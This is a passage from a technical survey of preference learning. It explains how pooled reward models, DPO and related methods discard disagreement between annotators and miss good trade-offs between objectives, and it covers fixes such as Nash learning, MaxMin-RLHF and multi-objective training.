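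Even the PLURAL models kept only about 18% of the variation between the profiles of the countries they were meant to represent. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data kept 30%, so the dataset contained at least some of the variation that DPO lost.

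## Disagreement between people hidden in one reward

Training can discard disagreement between people even if the candidates differ in the right ways and people's choices reflect that disagreement. Most developers fit one reward function, called a pooled reward, to comparisons from people who disagree, without recording who chose what.

Suppose 75% of people favor answer A over answer B by 1 unit of reward, and the other 25% favor B by 4 units. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the share of comparisons that A wins is

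$$0.75\,\sigma(1) + 0.25\,\sigma(-4) \approx 0.75\times 0.731 + 0.25\times 0.018 \approx 0.553.$$

A reward model fitted to these choices scores A 0.21 higher than B. But the average reward is 0.25 higher for B, because $0.75\times 1 - 0.25\times 4 = -0.25$. If the reference policy gives the answers equal probability and $\beta = 0.1$, the policy trained on this reward model gives A 89% of the time, while the best policy for the average reward gives B 92% of the time.

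The pooled reward is wrong because the logistic curve flattens as preferences get stronger. A preference of 1 unit for A raises a person's chance of choosing A from 50% to 73%, while a preference of 4 units against A lowers it from 50% to 2%. The minority's preference is four times as strong as the majority's but shifts their choices only about twice as far.

### Why more comparisons do not help

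Very different populations can produce the same win rate:

| Population | A's win rate | Average reward gap (A minus B) | Chance that a person repeats their choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% favor A by 1, 25% favor B by 4 | 55% | −0.25 | 70% |
| Everyone favors A by 0.21 | 55% | +0.21 | 51% |
| 25% favor A by 4, 75% favor B by 0.37 | 55% | +0.73 | 63% |

A million anonymous comparisons would give the win rate to within about 0.1 percentage points, but all three populations would still fit the data. This is an identification problem, meaning that no amount of this data can determine the quantity the developer wants.

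The last column shows what kind of data would help. If each person judged the pair twice, with independent noise each time, the developer could tell these three populations apart by how often people made the same choice both times. This requires knowing which two choices came from the same person, which an anonymous dataset doesn't show.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the labeler's identity or the instructions they followed. They prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons, however many there are. Their proof assumes that people always choose the answer they prefer. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues,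 2025) extends the result to noisy choices under any continuous model of choice, including Bradley-Terry, as long as there are at least two responses and two types of people.

### Adding up different people's rewards

The claim that B is better on average assumes that a unit of reward means the same thing for everyone. This is a strong assumption, because on the Bradley-Terry scale the minority's 4 units mean only that they choose B 98% of the time. They may choose it that consistently because they badly need B, or because the choice is easy but trivial. If each of their units should count for a quarter as much, the average gap becomes $0.75 - 0.25 = +0.5$, and A is better on average.

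Shirali and colleagues use the average across types of people as their target, but acknowledge that how to combine rewards is a social and political question. They also accept that people may not always have anything like a reward function.

This objection weakens the case for B, but it doesn't support the pooled reward. A 55% win rate doesn't show how many people prefer each answer. In the last population in the table, three quarters of people prefer B, yet A wins most comparisons.

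### Pooling as a voting rule

With three or more answers, a single reward usually can't reproduce all the pooled win rates, so training has to compromise between them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the result ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. In this setting, an answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating another answer:

$$\mathrm{BC}(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{y'} P(y \succ y'),$$

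where $m$ is the number of answers. The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons between uniformly random pairs, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Shirali and colleagues prove a similar result for DPO.

When people choose without noise, the Borda count is equivalent to replacing each person's reward for an answer with its rank among that person's preferences, then averaging the ranks. This compresses extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the effect with a college admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms students who need the grant.

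Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the pooled ranking matches the average-reward ranking if the variation between people is independent and has the same distribution for every answer, under a mild condition on that distribution. That assumption could be roughly true of small differences in taste, but it is false in the Pell Grant example, where one answer matters a great deal to a particular group.

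Borda counts can also favor answers that nobody likes much. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of reader:

| Reader | Short summary | Medium summary | Long summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count. It wins only 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others, so a trained policy would produce all the summaries with roughly equal probability. That is still a poor result, because at $\beta = 0.1$ the best policy for the average reward would make each of the other summaries 28 times as likely as the medium one.

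Because of the link with voting, labelers can also gain by misreporting their preferences, a well-known weakness of the Borda count. Someone who wants long summaries could reject a strong rival to a long summary every time it appears, even when they prefer it to the other answer, which lowers the rival's score and helps the long summary.

### How the choice of pairs changes the winner

An answer's Borda count depends on which other answers it is compared with, and therefore on how developers choose the pairs. In another example by Shirali and colleagues, half of people give three answers rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average reward, at 5. If the third answer makes up 2% of the sampled responses and the other two are equally common, DPO ranks the second answer highest. If the third answer's share rises to 4%, DPO ranks the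 first answer highest instead, because people prefer the first answer to the third 57% of the time but prefer the second to the third only 52% of the time.

The developer's sampling plan determines which answer wins, even though every answer appears in the data and the number of comparisons is unlimited. This problem is therefore different from coverage failures caused by missing responses.

Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to see how often this might happen with real opinions. They estimated rewards for the answer options from people's responses, then calculated Borda counts under different sampling plans. Changing the plan could reorder the options in 306 questions (20%) and change the top option in 136. In half of the cases, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough. The 20% rate may not carry over to preference datasets, because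 these are survey options rather than chatbot answers and the estimated rewards depend on a model of how people choose.

### Distortion: how much average utility pooling can cost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) quantifies the potential loss. It assumes that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa[u(y_1)-u(y_2)])$. The constant $\kappa$, which is the same for everyone, measures how reliably utility differences determine choices. These assumptions put everyone's utilities on one scale, so the objection to comparing utilities between people applies here too.

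If $U(\pi)$ is the average utility of a policy $\pi$ across people, its distortion in a given population is

$$\frac{\max_{\pi'} U(\pi')}{U(\pi)},$$

where $\pi'$ ranges over all policies within the same KL limit. A distortion of 2 means that the best allowed policy would give people twice as much utility on average. A method's distortion is its worst case over all populations.

If $\kappa = 4$ in the case with answers A and B, the majority gets a utility of 0.25 from A and 0 from B, and the minority gets 0 from A and 1 from B. A's average utility is 0.1875 and B's is 0.25, so always giving A has a distortion of 1.33.

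Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}.$$

Suppose people choose the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1% of the time. Then $\kappa$ is about 4.6 and $D(\kappa)$ is about 2.34. To see where this limit comes from, imagine that 2.3% of people get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other. Everyone else gets 0.01 from each ordinary answer and nothing from the special one. Every pair of answers then splits 50–50, so the comparisons can't be used to identify the special answer, even though its average utility is 0.023 and that of each other answer is only about 0.0098.

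If each person makes several comparisons, a method could in principle do better by using the links between that person's comparisons. The limit still applies to RLHF and to any other method that rarely picks an answer that loses to all the others.

Without a KL limit, RLHF's distortion is at most $D(\kappa)^2$, or about 5.5 when $\kappa = 4.6$. With one, it can grow exponentially in $\kappa$. The following example is based on Gölz and colleagues' proof, with $\kappa = 4.6$:

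| Answer | Utility for 96% of people | Utility for 4% of people | Average utility | Win rate against the excellent answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | – |
| Ordinary | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 | 4.6% |
| Niche | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 4.9% |

People prefer the ordinary answer to the niche one 70% of the time. But if almost every stored comparison involves the excellent answer, the reward model scores the other two mainly by how often they beat it, and the niche answer gets the higher score. If the reference policy also writes the excellent answer so rarely that the KL limit rules it out, RLHF trains the policy to give the niche answer, which gives people less than a fifth of the utility of the ordinary one.

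This failure requires a large mismatch between the compared responses and the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when they match. If developers choose the two responses in a pair together rather than independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit, even for a fixed $\kappa$.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning replaces the reward model with a preference model, $P(y\succ y'\mid x)$, which takes two responses and predicts how often people choose the first. It then looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats more than half the time:

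$$\pi_{\text{Nash}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big].$$

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) introduced a method that seeks a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete to write the answer that people prefer. The policy improves by competing against a mixture of its current and earlier versions. The experiments used text summarization. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the approach allows for circular preferences. The equilibrium can mix the answers in a cycle instead of picking one.

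Nash learning has a distortion of exactly $D(\kappa)$, the lowest that any method can guarantee from one comparison per person. Gölz and colleagues' proof is short. They first bound the win rate between any two policies, averaged over people, by a linear function of the policies' average utilities:

$$P(\pi\succ\pi') - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \kappa\left[\tfrac14\,U(\pi) - \ell\,U(\pi')\right], \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\kappa)-\frac12}{\kappa}.$$

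The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every allowed policy, including $\pi^*$, the one with the highest average utility. The left side is therefore at least zero when $\pi = \pi_{\text{Nash}}$ and $\pi' = \pi^*$. Rearranging gives $U(\pi^*)/U(\pi_{\text{Nash}}) \le 1/(4\ell) = D(\kappa)$.

The bound holds for any KL limit and any way of choosing pairs, as long as every pair has some chance of being compared. In the example with three answers, Nash learning uses the direct comparison between the ordinary and niche answers, so it picks the ordinary one. Nash learning still doesn't solve the identification problem. When 75% of people favor A by 1 and 25% favor B by 4, A wins 55% of comparisons, so Nash learning without a KL limit always chooses A, just as RLHF does. The better bound only limits how bad such a choice can be.

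*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) extends the same protection to groups within the population by letting the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to. The groups may overlap, but developers have to name them in advance and know each user's groups both in training and when the model answers. The algorithm keeps a distribution over answers for each group. When a user arrives, it combines the distributions of that user's groups, collects one comparison and updates those distributions.

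With enough comparisons, every named group gets a distortion of at most about $D(\kappa)$ relative to the best single policy for that group. A group whose members share a favorite answer can get a distortion close to 1, if the KL limit allows the policy to give that answer. The total number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy is roughly inversely proportional to a group's share of users, so small groups require more.

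Brodkey and colleagues tested this by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. The worst-off group's average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The theory covers one prompt with a fixed list of answers, so applying it to open-ended conversation would need more work.

### Linking each person's answers

Shirali and colleagues show that a small amount of information about annotators can improve DPO. Their method needs pairs of comparisons by the same person. From these, it estimates $V$, the variance between people in the reward gap between two responses, and uses it to correct the predicted win rate:

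$$P(y_1\succ y_2) \approx \sigma(h) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(h)\,V.$$

Here $h$ is the difference between the policy's implicit rewards for the two responses. Standard DPO uses only $\sigma(h)$. When the average gap between A and B is $-0.25$, DPO's formula predicts that A wins 44% of comparisons. Given the true variance, the corrected formula predicts 51%, which is closer to the actual 55%. The remaining error arises because a few people have very strong preferences, and the variance doesn't show which response they prefer.

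An exact method exists if someone of every type judges every pair. It trains only on pairs where all the types agree. Suppose there are four equally common types, three of which favor A by 1, while the fourth favors B by 4. The chances of a unanimous vote are

$$\text{for A: } \sigma(1)^3\,\sigma(-4) \approx 0.0070, \qquad \text{for B: } \sigma(-1)^3\,\sigma(4) \approx 0.0191.$$

B wins 73% of the unanimous votes, so the odds are $e$ to 1. Taking the logarithm and dividing by the number of types gives the correct average gap of 0.25 in B's favor. But the types agree on only 2.6% of votes, so the method discards the other 97.4%.

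Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable for a broad class of direct methods like DPO. If there are more than three types of people and the loss depends on the responses only through their probabilities under the policy and the reference policy, the loss can reliably find the best policy only by ignoring every vote that isn't unanimous. Developers can avoid the waste by training a separate reward model for each type, averaging the rewards and relabeling the data with the average. This requires more computing and storage, and enough data on each type.

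In an experiment on HH-RLHF prompts with three simulated annotator types who preferred different response lengths, training on unanimous votes raised DPO's agreement with the true average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%. But the experiment resampled the simulated votes for each pair until all three types agreed. Real annotators can't be resampled this way, so the experiment doesn't measure the method's main drawback.

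### Latent groups and the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) infers groups from people's choices. The method starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the one that best explains all of that person's choices, refits each model to its annotators' choices, and repeats. This requires several comparisons linked to each person. In the case with A and B, even a developer who knew both groups' rewards would learn little about a person's group from one choice of B, since 45% of those choices come from the majority.

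The method then trains one policy for the group that is worst off:

$$\max_\pi\,\min_u\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r_u$ is the reward for group $u$. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy in its favor.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested ordinary pooling on two simulated groups with opposing preferences. When the groups were the same size, the pooled reward model predicted the minority's choices with 70.4% accuracy. When the majority was ten times larger, that accuracy fell to 42%, worse than guessing. In one comparison judged by GPT-4, the MaxMin policy beat the initial model 57.5% of the time by the majority's standards and 60% by the minority's. A policy trained on a pooled reward with a 10 to 1 split won 55.1% and 45.1% of the time. GPT-4 also simulated the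 annotators, and the groups were designed to be distinct, so they were much easier to identify than groups of real people would be.

The paper also proves a lower bound on how far pooled RLHF falls short of each group's ideal policy. The bound grows as a group becomes smaller or more distinctive. Part of this shortfall comes from using one policy for everyone, which MaxMin-RLHF also does.

Maximizing the minimum also depends on the zero point of each person's reward, which comparisons don't determine. Ignoring the KL penalty, suppose each group's less preferred answer has a reward of 0. The rule then gives A 80% of the time, which leaves both groups with an average reward of 0.8. If the minority's rewards are all 10 points higher, the majority is always worse off, so the rule always gives A, even though both sets of rewards predict exactly the same choices between answers. For this reason,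 Shirali and colleagues exclude the rule and allow only weighted sums of people's rewards. Developers can still protect the worst-off group if they justify a zero point for each group from outside the data.

Small groups are also hard to serve because their reward models have little data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, address this by learning a set of shared features from everyone's comparisons, and only the weights on those features separately for each group. Their theory assumes known groups and rewards that are linear in known features of the text. They tested the method on writing movie reviews and solving math problems:

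| Minority share of data | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Math: MaxMin | Math: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

The scores are averages for the minority group. Training on the true rewards gave 0.808 for reviews and 0.415 for math. Sharing features helped most when the minority was small, but on math it did worse than MaxMin-RLHF at minority shares of 15% and 20%. A larger minority may have enough data of its own, so that shared features mostly add a constraint. Both tasks also gave the groups something in common by design. In the reviews, for example, both groups liked brevity, and only the minority also wanted a positive tone.

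Mukherjee and colleagues calculate how many comparisons are enough for the max-min objective. The total includes the usual comparisons for estimating rewards, plus additional ones for identifying which group is worst off. The additional number grows as $1/\Delta^4$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the worst-off group and the next one, measured by how random each group's ideal policy is. Halving the gap therefore multiplies the additional number by 16.

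### Ranges and ensembles of rewards

Some repairs don't require information about who made each choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single one. A wide range suggests that some hidden context affects how people judge the response.

They tested this on HH-RLHF, where some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The responses explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model trained only on helpfulness labels and 77% when it trained only on harmlessness labels, but just 53% when it trained on both. The method therefore detected the mixture without information about which labels judged which quality. Scoring each response near the bottom of its range also made the reward model safer. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, an ordinary reward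 model trained on both kinds of label preferred the harmful response 25.1% of the time. The best cautious version did so 13.4% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness was only 2 points lower.

A range of scores can show that people disagree, but not who disagrees. If the model describes each range by a mean and a variance, a 55% win rate for answer A means that A's mean is higher by 0.13 standard deviations of the difference in scores. A still ranks first, and the size of that standard deviation remains unknown. Cautious scoring also disadvantages minorities, because an answer that a few people love and most dislike has a wide range and gets a low score.

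*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward with a small set of weighted reward functions. The total weight of the functions that score one response above another should match the share of annotators who prefer it. If 55% of annotators choose response A over response B, functions with 55% of the weight should score A higher. Developers can then train one policy per reward function and show users several answers, let them pick a policy, or choose a policy at random according to the weights.

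Halpern and colleagues prove that about $1/\varepsilon$ reward functions can achieve an average squared error of $\varepsilon$, however many annotators there are. Finding a perfect set is computationally intractable in general, so they add one reward model at a time and train each on the errors that remain. On four datasets, two to four models matched the vote shares better than any single reward model that can only predict shares of 0% or 100%. That baseline is weak, because an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict 55%. But each model in the set represents a consistent point of view and can be used to train a separate policy.

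Matching vote shares doesn't recover the real groups. In the case with A and B, the weights would be 55% and 45%, although the population divides 75 to 25. The weights also wouldn't reflect the minority's stronger preference. Halpern and colleagues accept this limit and aim for any set that fits the votes.

### What the dataset has to record

| Method | Information needed besides the choices | Consequence if it is missing |
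|---|---|---|
| Nash learning; distributional preference learning | None | – |
| Pairwise calibrated rewards (Halpern and colleagues) | Several people's votes on each pair | A majority label hides the split |
| Corrected DPO (Shirali and colleagues) | Which comparisons came from the same person | No reliable estimate of the variance between people |
| MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty and colleagues) | Several linked comparisons per person | No way to assign people to groups |
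| SharedRep-RLHF (Mukherjee and colleagues) | Each annotator's group, known or inferred from linked comparisons | No way to learn group weights |
| Groupwise Nash learning (Brodkey and colleagues) | Each person's groups, in training and in use | Only a population-wide guarantee |
| Training on unanimous votes (Shirali and colleagues) | A vote from every type on each pair | No exact estimate of the average reward by this method |

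Many datasets lack even the vote split, because their creators reduce several votes to one majority label. This makes a narrow lead look much larger. If 55% of people prefer A to B and each label records the majority choice of 101 people, A will win about 86% of the labels.

Of HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment, only Community Alignment offers both linked choices and many people's votes on the same answers.

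A random identifier for each annotator would be enough to link their choices, and storing it during collection takes almost no effort. It can't be added later if nobody kept the original records. Developers can still ask new people to judge the old pairs, but the resulting vote splits and linked choices will reflect the new annotators' values, not those of the original annotators.

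## Trade-offs between objectives that the dataset does not show

A dataset can contrast the right values and still lack a good compromise between them. It covers trade-offs only if it contains good responses for each balance between objectives that a user may want. For example, each prompt about cleaning products might come with two stored answers. Answer A lists dangerous mixtures in enough detail to reproduce them, and scores 9 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness. Answer B contains only the advice to follow the labels, and scores 2 for helpfulness and 9 for harmlessness. Most users would want a third answer that names the mixtures to avoid, leaves out quantities and explains what to do after exposure. It would score 8 on both objectives, but the dataset has no such answer.

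Real datasets show signs of this problem. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) scored the responses in HH-RLHF with two reward models and found most of them clustered in the middle, with few near the best available trade-offs. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted how often different objectives favor different answers in a pair. In BeaverTails, a dataset about safety-related questions, helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted in 53.83% of pairs. In HelpSteer, where people rated answers on five qualities, at least two qualities conflicted in 17.94% of pairs. But a conflicting pair doesn't prove that a better compromise exists, because some requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions, may not have an answer that is both fully helpful and harmless.

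### What a conflicting pair teaches

The simplest way to train on two sets of labels is to compute a DPO loss for each and add them with weights. Suppose the helpfulness label prefers A and has weight $w$, while the harmlessness label prefers B and has weight $1-w$. Let $d = \beta\,(h_\pi(x,A) - h_\pi(x,B))$ be the gap between the two implicit rewards. The loss on this pair is

$$\mathcal{L}(d) = -w\log\sigma(d) - (1-w)\log\sigma(-d), \qquad \mathcal{L}'(d) = \sigma(d) - w.$$

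The loss is smallest when $\sigma(d) = w$, so the model learns that A should beat B with probability $w$. With equal weights, the best gap is $d = 0$, where training starts, so the two gradients cancel and the pair has no effect. Both logistic losses are positive, and their gradients always point in opposite directions but have equal size only at $d = 0$, so Li and colleagues' description of the losses as negatives of each other isn't exact.

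Small changes in the weights can have a large effect on the model's behavior. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the trained odds of A over B are $(w/(1-w))^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, raising $w$ from 0.5 to 0.6 changes the odds from even to about 58 to 1, so the model gives A 98% of the time instead of half the time. No choice of weights trains the model to prefer C, because C doesn't appear in the loss.

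A separate reward model for each objective doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of how much detail and how much caution an answer contains, with A at $(1,0)$, B at $(0,1)$ and C at $(1,1)$. We can learn only the difference between the two weights by comparing A with B. Adding 5 to both weights doesn't change the predicted preference between A and B, but it increases C's lead over each of them by 5. No number of labels on this pair can therefore show whether C is better. Comparisons on other prompts could, if they vary caution while holding detail fixed.

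Adding losses also gives a different result from adding rewards. In the earlier example, labelers found the list more helpful by 1 unit and the warning safer by 4 units, so the weighted reward is higher for the warning even with a weight of 0.75 on helpfulness. But the weighted loss depends on how often each label occurs, so minimizing it gives a 55% preference for the list. A pooled reward gives the same preference when the weights are shares of people.

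### Measuring a Pareto front

Researchers usually train or prompt a model at several weightings of the objectives, plot its average score on each objective, and summarize the resulting front with its hypervolume. For two objectives, this is the area between the front and a chosen reference point that is worse than every point on the front. For example, a front of $(4,1)$, $(3,3)$ and $(1,4)$ has a hypervolume of 11 with a reference point of $(0,0)$, and removing $(3,3)$ lowers it to 7. With a reference point of $(-10,-10)$, removing the same point lowers the hypervolume only from 191 to 187. Percentage differences in hypervolume are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the reference point.

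Hypervolume also doesn't measure whether the model delivers the balance a user requested. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) adds two measures that do, the weighted reward averaged over all the requested weights and the lowest weighted reward at any of them. But all these measures use average scores, so a model whose answers alternate between $(10,0)$ and $(0,10)$ does as well as one whose answers all score $(5,5)$.

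### Merging models and adding margins

The most direct way to offer several trade-offs is to run RLHF separately for every set of weights on the objectives, which takes a lot of compute. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) instead trains one specialist policy per objective, all from the same starting model, and then averages their parameters. Developers can give more weight to helpfulness by moving the average toward the helpful specialist, without further training.

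Merging works only if the merged model does at least as well on each objective as the average of the specialists' scores. If the specialists score $(9,2)$ and $(2,9)$, their midpoint should score at least $(5.5, 5.5)$. Rame and colleagues prove that this approximately holds in a simplified setting where the specialists' parameters remain close together. In their tests with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, merging did about as well as separate training. Measured by the area between the front and an ideal point, where lower is better, merging scored 0.367 against 0.340 for separate training on news summaries, and 1.176 against 1.186 on Reddit summaries. Yang and colleagues later found that separate training was consistently better.

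Rewarded Soups needs a reward model for each objective, but the labels can come from different datasets because a separate specialist model is trained independently on each objective. This independence also means that no training step rewards an answer for being good on more than one objective.

Multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), introduced in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023), trains directly for a chosen balance. It uses stored comparisons for one objective and a reward model for the other. Let $m$ be the second objective's reward for the preferred answer minus its reward for the rejected one. MODPO replaces $d$ in the DPO loss with

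$$z = \frac{d - (1-w)\,m}{w}.$$

This follows from the weighted objective. The best policy's reward gap is $w$ times the first objective's gap plus $(1-w)$ times the second's. Subtracting the second term and dividing by $w$ leaves the first objective's gap, which the labels measure. For the list and the warning, $w = 0.75$ and $m = -4$. The helpfulness labels imply $z = 1$, so $d = 0.75 - 1 = -0.25$. MODPO therefore correctly favors the warning, unlike the weighted loss.

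*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* describes MODPO as theoretically equivalent to multi-objective RLHF. DPO is similarly equivalent to ordinary RLHF but needs data with much better coverage of responses, so MODPO probably does too. MODPO updates its policy using only stored responses, and each new weighting of the objectives requires another training run.

Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tested whether developers can avoid some of those runs. They trained MODPO models at six weights between 0 and 1, then tried to match models trained directly at weights in between. Merging the two nearest models left an average gap of 1.14 points in helpfulness and harmlessness scores, compared with 1.69 for using the nearest one. But merging didn't give a closer match at every weight, and at 0.9 the merged model scored well below the directly trained one on helpfulness.

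### Rewards-in-Context and its online stage

Rewards-in-Context, by Yang and colleagues, trains a single model to generate responses with whatever combination of reward scores the prompt specifies. In the offline stage, reward models score every stored response, and developers write those scores into the prompt. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to reproduce the response. From a stored answer that scores high on helpfulness and low on harmlessness, for example, the model learns what an answer with those scores looks like. The method needs only responses and a reward model for each objective, without preference pairs or new labels.

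At inference, a formula converts the user's weights for the objectives into target scores, which go in the prompt. An objective with at least an average share of the weight gets the highest score found in the data, and the others get lower scores. With two equally weighted objectives, the prompt therefore specifies the maximum for both, even if no response in the dataset achieved both.

Yang and colleagues added an online stage because good trade-offs were scarce. The model answers 20,000 training prompts. Each prompt specifies the maximum score for every objective except one, which gets a random target. Reward models score the new answers, and a filter discards those that fall below the 70th percentile on every objective. Fine-tuning then continues on the remaining answers and a similarly filtered selection of stored ones.

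The filter is fairly weak, since an answer has to pass only one objective's threshold. If the scores were independent, 51% of answers would pass the filter, but only 9% would be above both thresholds. The filter removes answers that are below both thresholds, but it doesn't ensure that the rest are good compromises.

One round of the online stage improved the Pareto front compared with offline training alone, and Yang and colleagues also tested a second round. This suggests that the stored data lacked useful trade-offs. The evidence would be stronger if the main comparison included a model given the same extra training on stored responses only. Two online rounds raised the total compute from 54 to 153 GPU-hours, still about a tenth of the 1,477 used to train separate policies at five weights.

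The same reward models scored the new answers, selected them for training and evaluated the final policy, and no person judged the answers. When Lee and colleagues later re-scored answers from several methods with reward models that none of the methods had used in training, the results for Rewards-in-Context collapsed. The online stage can fill a gap in the responses, but whether people would like the new answers depends on how well the reward models generalize.

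### Minimum scores instead of weights

Users may find it easier to set a minimum acceptable score for an objective than to give it a weight. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* describes MOPO, a method that maximizes one main objective while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds. For example, developers could maximize helpfulness while requiring an average harmlessness score of at least 6.

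Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, analyze this kind of problem for a fixed dataset. An oracle here is a source of preference labels, which could be a group of people or a criterion such as safety. Two oracles label the same pairs, developers fit a reward model to each set of labels, and the policy solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_1] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_2] \ge J_{\min}.$$

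If some policy exceeds the minimum, the solution is also the best policy for $r_1 + \lambda r_2$, for some $\lambda \ge 0$. The algorithm searches for that $\lambda$, increasing it when the average second score is below the minimum and reducing it when the score is above. So a minimum on an *average* score doesn't allow any trade-off that a weighted sum would miss, but it lets developers set the minimum they want and have the algorithm find the weight.

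Latham and Moharrami bound how far the returned policy can fall below the minimum because of errors in the learned reward. With good coverage, the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ comparisons. A stricter version of the algorithm raises the minimum by the size of the possible error, so that with high probability the policy meets the original one. The guarantee requires that rewards be linear in known features and that the comparisons vary those features in every direction. The dataset with only A and B fails the second condition. The minimum applies only on average over prompts, so individual answers can still be harmful.

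To illustrate the method, they used about 74,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, maximizing safety subject to a minimum for helpfulness. The average safety score rose from $-1.90$ to $-1.60$ and the helpfulness score from $-0.89$ to $-0.65$, almost exactly the required minimum. The policy could choose only between the two stored answers to each prompt, so both scores improved without any new answers. One likely reason is that in some pairs the same answer is both safer and more helpful. These gains end once the policy always picks the better answer in such pairs, and further improvement on the other pairs would need an answer like C.

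The experiment gives little support to the guarantee. It used learned rewards both to train and to evaluate the policy, and its step-size rule differed from the theorem's. The error bound also depends inversely on a constant that shrinks exponentially as the reward parameters grow. With the fitted parameters, whose norm reached about 116, that constant is roughly $10^{-101}$, so the bound is far larger than any score change in the experiment.

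### Three causes of a poor Pareto front

A model may offer poor trade-offs because the data lack good compromises, because the objectives' gradients conflict during training, or because a weighted sum of the objectives doesn't favor the compromise that users want. These problems need different remedies, but many experiments change more than one thing at a time.

Li and colleagues trained models on equal-sized datasets with conflicts between objectives in 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of pairs. More conflict gave worse Pareto fronts, and at 90% one method was hardly better than the untrained model. They attribute this to contradictory training signals. But that method was the DPO version of Rewarded Soups, which trains a separate model for each objective, so the gradients for the two objectives are never combined. A more likely explanation is that only pairs without a conflict contain an answer that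 is better on both objectives. Models trained on the low-conflict datasets also offered users a narrower range of trade-offs.

A better test is to add compromises while keeping the objectives the same. Li and colleagues had the model write new answers to prompts with conflicting pairs, criticize and revise them, and keep those it estimated to be better than both stored answers on every objective. They then trained the model to prefer each new answer to the stored ones. On BeaverTails, this improved helpfulness by an average of 2.1 points and harmlessness by 3.0. Further training on the original conflicting pairs alone gave the worst results of the alternatives they tried. Adding new answers to pairs that didn't conflict gave no improvement. Together, these comparisons are good evidence that missing compromises were part of the problem.

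Some of the new answers were not actually better on both objectives. On BeaverTails, they were much more harmless on average than the stored answers, but scored 0.4 lower on helpfulness than the answers preferred for helpfulness. The model had estimated the rewards from what it learned from stored labels, and those estimates were partly wrong.

Conflicting gradients can cause a trade-off between objectives. To isolate this cause, researchers can change only the update rule and keep the data and weights fixed. Suppose the gradients of the helpfulness and harmlessness losses are $(4,1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Their average is $(1.5,1)$, and a small step against it reduces the helpfulness loss but increases the harmlessness loss. A small step against $(0,1)$ would reduce both.

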